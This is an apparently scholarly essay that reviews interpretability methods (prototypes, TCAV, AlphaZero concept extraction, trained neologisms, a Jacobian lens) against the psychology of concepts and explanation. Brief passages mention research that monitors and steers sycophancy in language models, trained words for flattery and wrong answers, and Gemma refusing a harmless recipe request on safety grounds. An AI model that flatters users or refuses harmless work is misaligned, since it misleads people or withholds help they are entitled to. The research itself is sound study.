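Kim and colleagues tested whether prototypes help people by asking 24 participants to match recipes to groups, using only the recipes' ingredients. Participants saw the ingredients of each group's prototype for half of the questions and, for the other half, equally long lists of top ingredients from a standard topic model, which represents a group by how often each ingredient occurs. They matched 85.9 per cent of the recipes correctly with prototypes and 71.3 per cent with lists, in about the same time.

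Participants did better with prototypes but didn't report preferring them, so asking them what they liked would have missed the benefit. The study doesn't show whether marking the important features helps, because the researchers left the marks out. It also used groups that a person could identify by looking. The researchers reran the topic model until its groups were recognisable, which was fair to the competing method but makes the result less informative about messy data.

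The paper's psychology comes mainly from research on decisions. It cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon on problem solving and Gary Klein on fire officers, who match a new fire to a typical one and do what usually works. It doesn't cite Rosch, Medin or Nosofsky. It defines a prototype as the "exemplar that is most representative" of its group, although psychologists use "prototype" and "exemplar" for competing accounts of how people store categories. The program resembles Rosch's account in using one representative for each category, and its important features are a little like the selective attention in Nosofsky's model. But the paper doesn't draw on either, and its experiment doesn't test whether people store categories this way.

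### Prototypes and criticisms

A single real case can mislead as badly as an average. The best representative of kind A is the 3-millimetre beetle, since it is close in length to the 2-millimetre one. A person who saw only that beetle would not guess that a kind-A beetle could be 10 millimetres long, and would probably misclassify the new beetle.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore add criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly. Their method, MMD-critic, takes its name from maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections differ. It first picks prototypes by giving each possible set a score:

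2 × (average similarity of the data to the prototypes) − (average similarity among the prototypes)

The first term raises the score when the prototypes resemble much of the data, and the second lowers it when they are similar to one another. The method adds one prototype at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most. Under certain mathematical conditions, this procedure achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible score.

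To find criticisms, the method compares each remaining item's average similarity to all the data with its average similarity to the prototypes. A large difference means that the prototypes misrepresent that part of the data. With the three A beetles, the earlier similarity rule and a single prototype of 3, the calculation is as follows:

- The 10-millimetre beetle has an average similarity of 0.334 to the three beetles and 0.001 to the prototype, a difference of 0.333.
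- The 2-millimetre beetle has an average similarity of 0.456 to the three beetles and 0.368 to the prototype, a difference of 0.088.

The method chooses the 10-millimetre beetle as the criticism. When it chooses several criticisms, it also tends to choose ones that differ from each other. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues used a similarity curve with a slightly different shape, but similarity still falls with distance. The averages are closely related to the sums in Nosofsky's rule, although the researchers took them from statistics.

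On photographs of two breeds of dog, the method picked out dogs in costumes, dogs in motion and a black-and-white picture. The researchers then ran a small pilot study, which Wittawat Jitkrittum (2017) describes in slides for a journal club. Participants assigned a new picture to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They got 87.5 per cent right with prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes alone, 55 per cent with randomly chosen pictures, and 56 per cent with a large unsorted set. They took longer with the criticisms, at 1.37 minutes a question compared with 1.04 for prototypes alone.

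But the study had only four participants, who each answered 18 scored questions. If the questions were divided evenly, the advantage of adding criticisms was two or three answers. In the reviews NIPS published with the paper (2016), one reviewer wrote that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well. Another thought the method should have been compared with existing ways of finding outliers.

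A later user study by Stock and Cisse didn't find the same benefit. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reports 50.64 for MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms together and 53.18 for its prototypes alone. Stock and Cisse got better results by choosing examples based on how easily a small, deliberate alteration changed the classifier's answer. Criticisms seem sensible to me, but these two studies don't establish that they help.

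Later work on datasets still uses the idea of prototypes and criticisms. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) lists ProtoDash as another method that finds both. *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing data for people to label, likens its typical and atypical samples to prototypes and criticisms. It suggests that atypical samples might help labelers be more accurate, but leaves this for future work.

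MMD-critic has a somewhat better psychological rationale than the Bayesian Case Model. In the slides for their talk on the method, Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people reason from examples and tend to overgeneralise. Criticisms are meant to correct this overgeneralisation. However, Kim and colleagues didn't use research on how people learn categories from examples and non-examples, and a reviewer advised them to look at it.

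### Testing with concept activation vectors

Prototypes and criticisms show a person what a collection of data looks like. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents Kim's next method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), for examining the inside of a trained neural network. A user could use it to test whether stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra". The network doesn't need to have learned "striped" as a label, because the user defines the concept by supplying examples.

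1. The user collects photos of striped things and some random photos. For some concepts, 30 photos were enough.
2. The network processes both sets, and the user records its activations, the numbers that it computes at one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the striped photos from those of the random ones. If there were two activations for each photo, the boundary would be a straight line on a graph.
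4. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
5. For each zebra photo, the user calculates how the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved a tiny step in that direction. Mathematicians call this a directional derivative.
6. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which the derivative is positive.
7. The user repeats the procedure with new random photos, typically 500 times, and keeps the result only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

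The derivative for a photo x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the photo's activations, h for the rest of the network, which turns them into a zebra score, and v for the concept vector, scaled to a length of 1. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation.

For example, a layer might have only two activations and a stripe vector of (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photo is (2, −1), the derivative S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score, so the photo counts as positive. For another photo, the gradient is (1, −1) and S is −0.2, so it doesn't count. If 80 of 100 zebra photos have positive derivatives, the TCAV score is 0.80.

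In the Quanta interview, Kim describes the score more simply, as the amount by which adding pictures of the concept raises the probability of a prediction. The paper's score does not measure that amount. It would still be 0.80 if the derivative for all 80 positive photos were 0.001 instead of 0.4. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean that stripes make up 80 per cent of the decision or make the label "zebra" 80 per cent more probable.

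She also says that the statistical test rejects a concept whose vector has the same effect as a random one. In the paper, the test compares the scores from the repeated runs with 0.5, since a meaningless direction should be as likely to score high as low. A concept that consistently scores 0.1 also passes, because moving towards it usually lowers the zebra score. A concept can pass without being important: if 500 scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would be more than four standard errors from 0.5, and the concept would pass.

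Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers. As they expected, stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. They also applied TCAV to a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild cases, it gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm typical of the next grade up, and the model often put mild cases in that grade. The explanation thus pointed to a plausible fault in a specialist's own vocabulary, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

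They also tested TCAV in an experiment where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong, then tested the networks without captions. A network that still did well must have been using the picture. TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

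The comparison was uneven because the researchers measured what people understood from saliency maps but compared TCAV scores directly with the networks' behaviour, without asking anyone to interpret the scores. Someone who interpreted a TCAV score of 0.80 as Kim's interview suggests would misunderstand it, even if the calculation was sound.

### How much psychology TCAV contains

TCAV starts, like the exemplar account, from a set of examples, but it then reduces them to one direction and uses only that direction to test the zebra photos. No single cut-off in length separates the beetles of kind A from those of kind B, because all the B lengths lie between two of the A lengths. Someone who remembered the six beetles could still sort them, but a linear classifier could do so only if the network had already rearranged the lengths so that the two kinds lay on opposite sides of a boundary. Kim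 and colleagues cite evidence that networks often arrange information this way, but that evidence doesn't show that people represent concepts as directions.

The direction also contains no theory. It may show that the zebra score rises with stripes, but not that zebras inherit their stripes or that a horse with painted stripes is still a horse. The only psychological work the paper cites is Klein's, which supports using examples in general. Otherwise, the method rests on the everyday observation that people would rather talk about stripes than pixels, which is probably right and doesn't require any of the four accounts of concepts.

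Kim told Quanta that medical experts usually arrive with a list of concepts they care about and want to test. TCAV lets them do this without a theory of how they acquired those concepts. Its limits are more practical. Kim says a concept has to be expressible in the model's medium, so "love" is very hard to test on an image classifier. The user also has to trust that the examples picked out the intended concept.

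### What the examples have in common

A vector built from photos can only represent what distinguishes one set of photos from another. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pictures of pinstripes. A user who labelled this vector "leadership" would have mistaken a measure of suits for a measure of leadership.

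In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) found that the choice of photos used to define concepts can change an explanation, even when the concepts are simple objects. They studied a single network that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene, and explained it using two collections of labelled photos, ADE20k and Pascal. One method they used explains a label as a weighted sum of concepts. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

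The researchers then built TCAV vectors for 32 concepts from each collection and compared each concept's two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was only about 0.08, although the vectors recognised their concepts reasonably well in the collection they came from. This could happen if the collections differ in what surrounds an object. If the rocks in one collection are mostly on beaches and those in the other are mostly on mountains, one classifier can do well by detecting sand and the other by detecting snow. The researchers suspect differences of this general kind. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal photos and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k photos.

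They compared the vectors rather than the final TCAV scores, so the results don't show how often a user would reach a different conclusion. As a partial remedy, they recommend using photos similar to the ones the network was trained on. This is easier with TCAV than with methods that have a fixed list of concepts, because users can supply their own examples. A doctor could use eye scans from the clinic where the model will be used. But a small set of scans from one clinic may share other features, such as the make of camera, and the vector could reflect those as well.

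Ramaswamy and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether networks use these concepts at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network first learns to recognise toilets and then uses them to recognise bathrooms. They measured how easily a simple classifier could learn each scene and concept from a network's features, with higher scores meaning easier. Bathroom scored 43.3, higher than toilet (39.9), shower (18.8) and bathtub (11.1). Across the dataset, the median was 37.5 for scenes and 7.6 for concepts.

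They conclude that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the label it explains. This seems too strict to me, because a network could combine several poor detectors, for toilets, taps and tiles, into a good detector for bathrooms. But given the result, we can't assume that the network recognized the bathroom by first recognizing the toilet. The researchers note that these methods find correlations, and suggest generating images with and without a concept to see whether the network's answer changes.

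### How many concepts people can use

Some concept-based methods use many concepts. One that labels individual neurons uses 1,197, and a model that predicts bird species from intermediate concepts such as wing colour uses 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online how many concepts they could handle.

Each participant saw ten photos. Some participants identified which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in each photo, then guessed which of four labels the model had chosen. The others saw ten example images for each label instead of concepts. For the participants with concepts, the last column shows how often the explanation's formula, applied to their selections, gave the label the model had chosen.

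| Explanation | Concepts in the photo recognised | Median time per photo | Model's label correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

As the list of concepts grew, people recognised a smaller share of them and took longer. When asked separately to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82 per cent preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent preferred 64. The researchers derive an upper limit of 32 concepts from these results.

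The limit of 32 concepts mostly reflects preference. Participants predicted the model's label about as accurately with 8 concepts as with 32, and the researchers didn't test longer lists on this task. They also expect that a developer looking for a fault might accept more complexity than their participants, who knew little about machine learning. A limit of 32 for everyone would therefore be hard to defend, but the study doesn't support showing people hundreds of concepts.

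I find the last row of the table more troubling for concept-based explanation, because ten ordinary pictures with no concepts attached did nearly as well as a list of eight concepts, in two-thirds of the time. The paper cites earlier work in which people preferred concepts to examples and heatmaps because concepts resemble human reasoning. At least for this task, that resemblance seems to have made the explanations more attractive but not much more useful. The result also fits the exemplar account, since people apparently got a workable idea of each label from a few remembered pictures.

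### Concepts in language models

Researchers have applied the same ideas to language models, where the findings again depend on the examples used. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, reports that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could seem to respond to one simple concept in sentences from one collection of text and to a different concept in sentences from another.

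TCAV's central step, finding a direction by contrasting two sets of examples, was still in use in 2025. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues find a direction for a trait, such as sycophancy, by taking the difference between a language model's average activations when its answers show the trait and when they don't. They use the direction to monitor the model and to make its answers more or less sycophantic. Changing the answers this way is a more direct test of whether the direction affects behaviour than counting positive derivatives, as TCAV does.

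*AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, also 2025) compares several ways of finding and using such directions. Simple differences between averages were among the best at detecting whether a concept was present in a text. But an ordinary written instruction was better at making a model write about a concept than any method that altered the activations, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be a poor way to control the model.

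Both papers evaluate a direction by how well it detects or changes something in the model, and neither tests whether it improves a person's understanding. The concepts also still come from people. For example, a researcher has to think of sycophancy and collect examples of it before the method can detect it.

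## Concepts that a model has and people lack

A method that starts from human concepts, as TCAV does with stripes, can only test ideas that someone has already had. Been Kim illustrates what such methods miss with two overlapping sets, H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. Existing words work well enough in the overlap. If a chess program moves a piece to protect its king, for example, a commentator can say so and players will understand. But people have no ready word for what lies only in M, and a commentator who borrows the nearest familiar one brings in human associations that may not fit.

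Kim and her collaborators often cite move 37 of the second game in the 2016 match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol. The move astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win. But a surprising move doesn't prove that a program has a concept people lack, because it may only have calculated further ahead. To show that it has such a concept, researchers have to extract the concept and teach it to someone.

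### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint later published in the journal PNAS, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful and free of irrelevant detail. They count a concept as useful if teaching it helps another player, human or machine.

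AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that when the search favoured one continuation over a clearly worse one, a concept explained the difference. They recorded the network's activations along both continuations and looked for a vector v that met this condition at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

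Here z⁺ denotes the activations in the chosen continuation and z⁻ those in the rejected one. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. To leave out irrelevant detail, the method favours vectors whose entries have a small sum of absolute values. For example, suppose the activations are (3, 1) in the chosen continuation and (1, 1) in the rejected one. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) both separate them by 2, but the method favours (1, 0) because the second activation is the same in both continuations, so a nonzero second entry would increase the sum without increasing the separation.

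The researchers wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, so they used only positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This still produced many vectors. Some represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered the vectors twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed only if the student learned more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since training on any good moves might improve a weak player. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

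The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They then tested how well they could reconstruct each concept vector from the activations in each set, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones.

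Novelty in this sense depends on which games are sampled. A grandmaster may know an idea that is missing from the sample because it rarely comes up in play or seems too risky against a human opponent. The filter also represents human games only through AlphaZero's network, which may not represent them as a player would.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best players. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and part of its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or definition for any concept, so they had to generalise from examples.

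Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, and the number of puzzles per phase gives the counts.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per phase | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle, and the first accounted for nearly half the total gain. The players solved different puzzles before and after, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have varied in difficulty. The scores also compare each player only with his or her own earlier result. A grandmaster who had studied randomly chosen AlphaZero moves might have improved too, by getting used to the program's style. The researchers ruled out that explanation for the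 student network, but they can't rule it out for the grandmasters from these scores.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Some players mentioned that move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where one grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

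The researchers say players already knew about provoking pawn weaknesses, and queen sacrifices are also familiar. The combination seemed new, as did its use in positions where it goes against human rules of thumb. The study therefore gives better evidence that AlphaZero applies known ideas in unfamiliar ways than that it has ideas wholly outside human chess. Schut and colleagues count both as superhuman knowledge, so their set M − H includes more than concepts that people lack.

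### The argument for new words

The chess puzzles avoided the problem of language only because chess champions are exceptionally good at seeing what positions have in common. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines should develop new words, or neologisms. Some would name human concepts for machines to use, and others would name machine concepts for people to use.

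Hewitt and colleagues start from the idea that people and machines sort the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked how positive a text was. Readers who see that label will assume the unit responds to what people call sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues think researchers are especially prone to this mistake because they hope to find human-like ideas in their models. Calling the unit's concept "sentiment-M" instead would remind them that it only partly overlaps with the human concept, and that someone still has to find out where the two differ.

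They also argue that words help people choose a level of detail. A full record of a network's arithmetic is exact but unusable, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict a move. People drop words that are too specific to reuse or too general to be informative, so the words that remain in a language tend to avoid both faults. "Doomscrolling" caught on because it names something common that otherwise takes a sentence to describe.

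A new word is useful only to someone who can learn what it means. Hewitt and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help from someone more capable. A successful neologism should name something in that zone. Schut and colleagues likewise recruited world-class players because those players were the most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas. A machine concept may therefore be teachable only to specialists, in which case it would not help the refused loan applicant.

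### Training a word

A language model converts each word or word fragment, called a token, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add one new token to the vocabulary and put it into ordinary prompts. For each prompt they supply two responses, one that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts the new token's embedding until the model favours the first response over the second:

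minimise over E(w) the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

E(w) is the embedding of the new word w, x is a prompt containing w, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, and L is a penalty that falls as the model comes to favour y⁺. Training changes only E(w), so the model behaves exactly as it did before on prompts that leave w out. Users can combine w with other words in a prompt.

The first demonstration used a trained word for length. When prompts asked Google's Gemma model in plain English to "ensure" that a response fell within a range such as 600 to 1,000 words, none of its responses to the test questions did. Replacing "ensure" with the trained word made many more responses long enough.

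The second was a word for diversity, trained on successive, deliberately different answers from a stronger model. The researchers tested it by having Gemma guess the correct number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 attempts 69 per cent of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20 per cent even after 100 attempts. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and it was much more likely to find the number.

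Length and diversity are human concepts, so these results show people communicating with a machine. Only a third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word, "good-M", on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma then gave "extremely good-M" responses an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M" ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good-M, the model refused on safety grounds. This is a useful hint that Gemma gives refusals low scores, but the researchers could have learned that by reading the scores, and they didn't test whether the word helped anyone else understand the model.

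### Objections to the need for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue against the view that the gap between models' concepts and people's will close by itself because larger models already write and reason more like people. They say that models still react to changes in a prompt that mean nothing to a person, and that a machine that outperforms people must be doing something people don't yet know how to do. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because some of AlphaZero's strength comes from calculation, which people may understand perfectly well even though they can't copy it.

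A more serious objection is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them to describe a new thing. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but say that the descriptions would be long and hard to build on. Someone without the word "house" could describe one every time, but would struggle to talk about houseboats. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's title that understanding is impossible without them.

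Other researchers would prefer a complete map of a network's circuits, with the function of each part. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps can keep up as models grow. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without understanding the worm. The comparison is not quite fair, because researchers can record and alter every activation in a network, which biologists can't do in a worm. But someone would still have to describe the finished map in terms that people can follow.

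### Asking a model what the word means

Four Google DeepMind researchers, including all three who had proposed the method, tested it further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). They trained new words for seven simple concepts on a small Gemma model, then asked the model to describe each word or list synonyms. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect.

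The table gives the share of the gap that each method closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Model's description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
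| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

For most of these concepts, the model's description in ordinary English worked about as well as the new word. The exception was frequent use of "like". That concept is easy to express in English, so the fault was in the model's description. On five more complex concepts from AxBench, the new words scored about the same as written descriptions. These results favour the objection that existing words are enough, at least for concepts that people chose.

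In an informal trial, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word it had been trained to answer with a single sentence, and it offered "lack". When they asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes both models answer more briefly but doesn't mean brevity to people.

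This is a small example of a familiar word having an unfamiliar meaning inside a model. It also shows that a description can pass the test and still mislead the person who reads it, because the test measures the description's effect on the model.

### A global workspace in a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) instead looked for the internal states that a model can put into words. They took their framework from global workspace theory in cognitive science. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly run without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, from which many other processes can read it. A person can then report it and reason with it.

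To find similar states in Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The activations at one layer are h. J is the average effect of a small change in them on the network's final layer, at the current token and later ones, across a thousand prompts. Norm rescales the product of J and h, W turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model produce at some point, though not necessarily next.

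For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in two Claude models and 54 per cent in a smaller one.

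Other tasks didn't depend on these states. The researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped its "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each token. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions.

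These experiments measured what the states do, and the states only partly match the theory. The researchers defined the states by their effect on words, which partly guarantees the link with verbal report but not the roles in reasoning and selective use. Brains are thought to sustain a workspace through loops of activity, and a language model has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. The researchers also didn't show that the rest of the network consists of separate specialised processes.

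Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop a neuronal version of global workspace theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report was still changing during their exchanges with the company, partly because of their questions. Their paper is one of the invited responses introduced in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

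Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the result does not show whether a model has such experience.

The finding is partly encouraging about the overlap between Kim's two sets. Some of the model's reasoning passes through states that correspond to ordinary words, and the swaps show that the model uses "spider" at least partly as people do. But the lens can only list tokens in the vocabulary, so even "prompt injection", a term for hidden instructions planted in a model's input, shows up as two separate words. The states it picks out account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. At some points the top words make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether the cause is noise, a concept without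 a one-token name, or something meaningful that they have failed to recognise.

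## Explanation as communication between two parties

People usually explain something because somebody asked, and they fit the answer to the question and the person. A researcher who finds the word "spider" among a model's internal states has learned something about the model but hasn't yet answered anyone's question. Miller's survey, published as a journal article in 2019, brought psychological research on how people explain things to each other into explainable AI. Miller draws four main findings from this research: people ask why one thing happened rather than another, pick out a few causes from many, give probability less weight than one might expect, and follow the rules of conversation.

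### The unspoken alternative

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". People often leave the foil unspoken and rely on the listener to guess it.

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, shows that the answer to a why-question depends on which foil, or contrasting case, the explainer guesses the questioner has in mind. His example is why the United States dropped an atom bomb on Japan. If the foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, the usual answer is that the bomb saved hundreds of thousands of lives. If the foil is dropping a bomb on North Korea in 1951, the answer is that in 1945 the United States didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies. The war with Japan was also a necessary condition, but it doesn't answer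 the first question, because the two countries would have been at war in either case.

Lipton turned this into a rule that an explanation should cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller applies the rule to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If the program labels a picture "fly" rather than "beetle", mentioning six legs is useless, because beetles also have six. In the program's simple scheme, flies have five eyes and beetles have two, so the explanation should cite the number of eyes.

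People seem to apply the rule without being told to. In an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, participants who described robots mentioned many features, while those who explained why a robot belonged to its category focused on the features that distinguished the categories.

The refused loan applicant could have several foils in mind. Her income is 30 and her debt is 12, both in thousands, so she scores 0.5 × 30 − 12 = 3 and needs 5. If she wonders why the lender refused her rather than approving her, the answer is that her score is 2 points too low. If she wonders why it approved a neighbour with the same income, the answer might be that the neighbour owes only 5. If she wonders why it approved her last year, when she earned the same and owed 9, the answer is the extra 3 of debt.

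A system that receives only the question "Why did you refuse me?" has to work out the foil, the alternative outcome the user has in mind. Miller suggests asking the user, or assuming that the foil is whatever normally happens. Reading the question as "Why refuse rather than not refuse?" doesn't help much, because a full answer would have to list every cause, as Lipton showed.

Some questions may have no foil. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, while curious people may just want to know how a fact came about. I find this plausible, because an auditor who wants to know how the lender reaches its decisions isn't necessarily comparing one outcome with another.

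### Which causes people mention

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, in which a teenager under the influence of drugs drives a truck into the car of a Mr Jones. Hilton counted over 20 events and 30 causes in the story. Some participants read that Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and others that he had taken his normal route but left early. All of them completed a sentence beginning "if only". The first group more often changed the route, and the second more often changed the time, so both tended to pick out what was unusual. Participants who took the side of the teenager's family more often changed something the teenager had done.

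People also pick causes that somebody could have controlled. Girotto and colleagues gave participants a story about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious. She later died. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control, such as heavy traffic, had also delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

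The preference for unusual causes also accounts for how people explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The explosion required oxygen in the atmosphere, but people cite the faulty seals. According to Hilton and Slugoski, they do so because there is oxygen at every launch, and the speaker assumes that the listener knows this. Cheng and Novick (1991) offer a rival account, which measures a cause by a difference in probabilities:

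P(effect | factor present) − P(effect | factor absent)

Faulty seals make an explosion more probable, so the difference in probability with and without them is positive. The difference can't be calculated for oxygen, because no shuttle has launched without it. On both accounts, the seals are the better explanation here, but a developer can estimate a difference in probabilities from data, whereas predicting what users will find abnormal requires knowing something about them.

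People select causes when they explain things to each other, but this doesn't prove that a system should do the same for them. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct and how complete they were. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the best mental models of the recommender, though they took more effort. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them. A short explanation may therefore work best when the user can easily ask for the rest.

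### Simple and probable explanations

Miller sums up the third finding as "probabilities probably don't matter". He means that statistics make poor explanations. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50 per cent, because she wants to know the cause. He also means that people don't necessarily prefer the explanation most likely to be true.

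Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested this second claim in four experiments. Participants played a doctor whose alien patient had two symptoms, and chose the most satisfying explanation. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one symptom each. In the first experiment, with 48 participants, 96 per cent of those not told how common the diseases were chose the single disease. When two diseases each explained both symptoms, 92 per cent of participants chose the more common one.

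The second experiment set simplicity against probability. Each of the 144 participants read how many of the 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases occur independently, the chance of having both is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 0.67, and the chance of having the single disease is about 0.07. The pair is about ten times as probable, but 39 per cent of participants still chose the single disease.

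In the third experiment, 108 participants saw pictures of individual aliens testing positive or negative for each disease instead of reading the totals. The table compares the results of the two experiments.

| Odds of the single disease against the pair | Chose the single disease after reading totals | Chose the single disease after seeing individual cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
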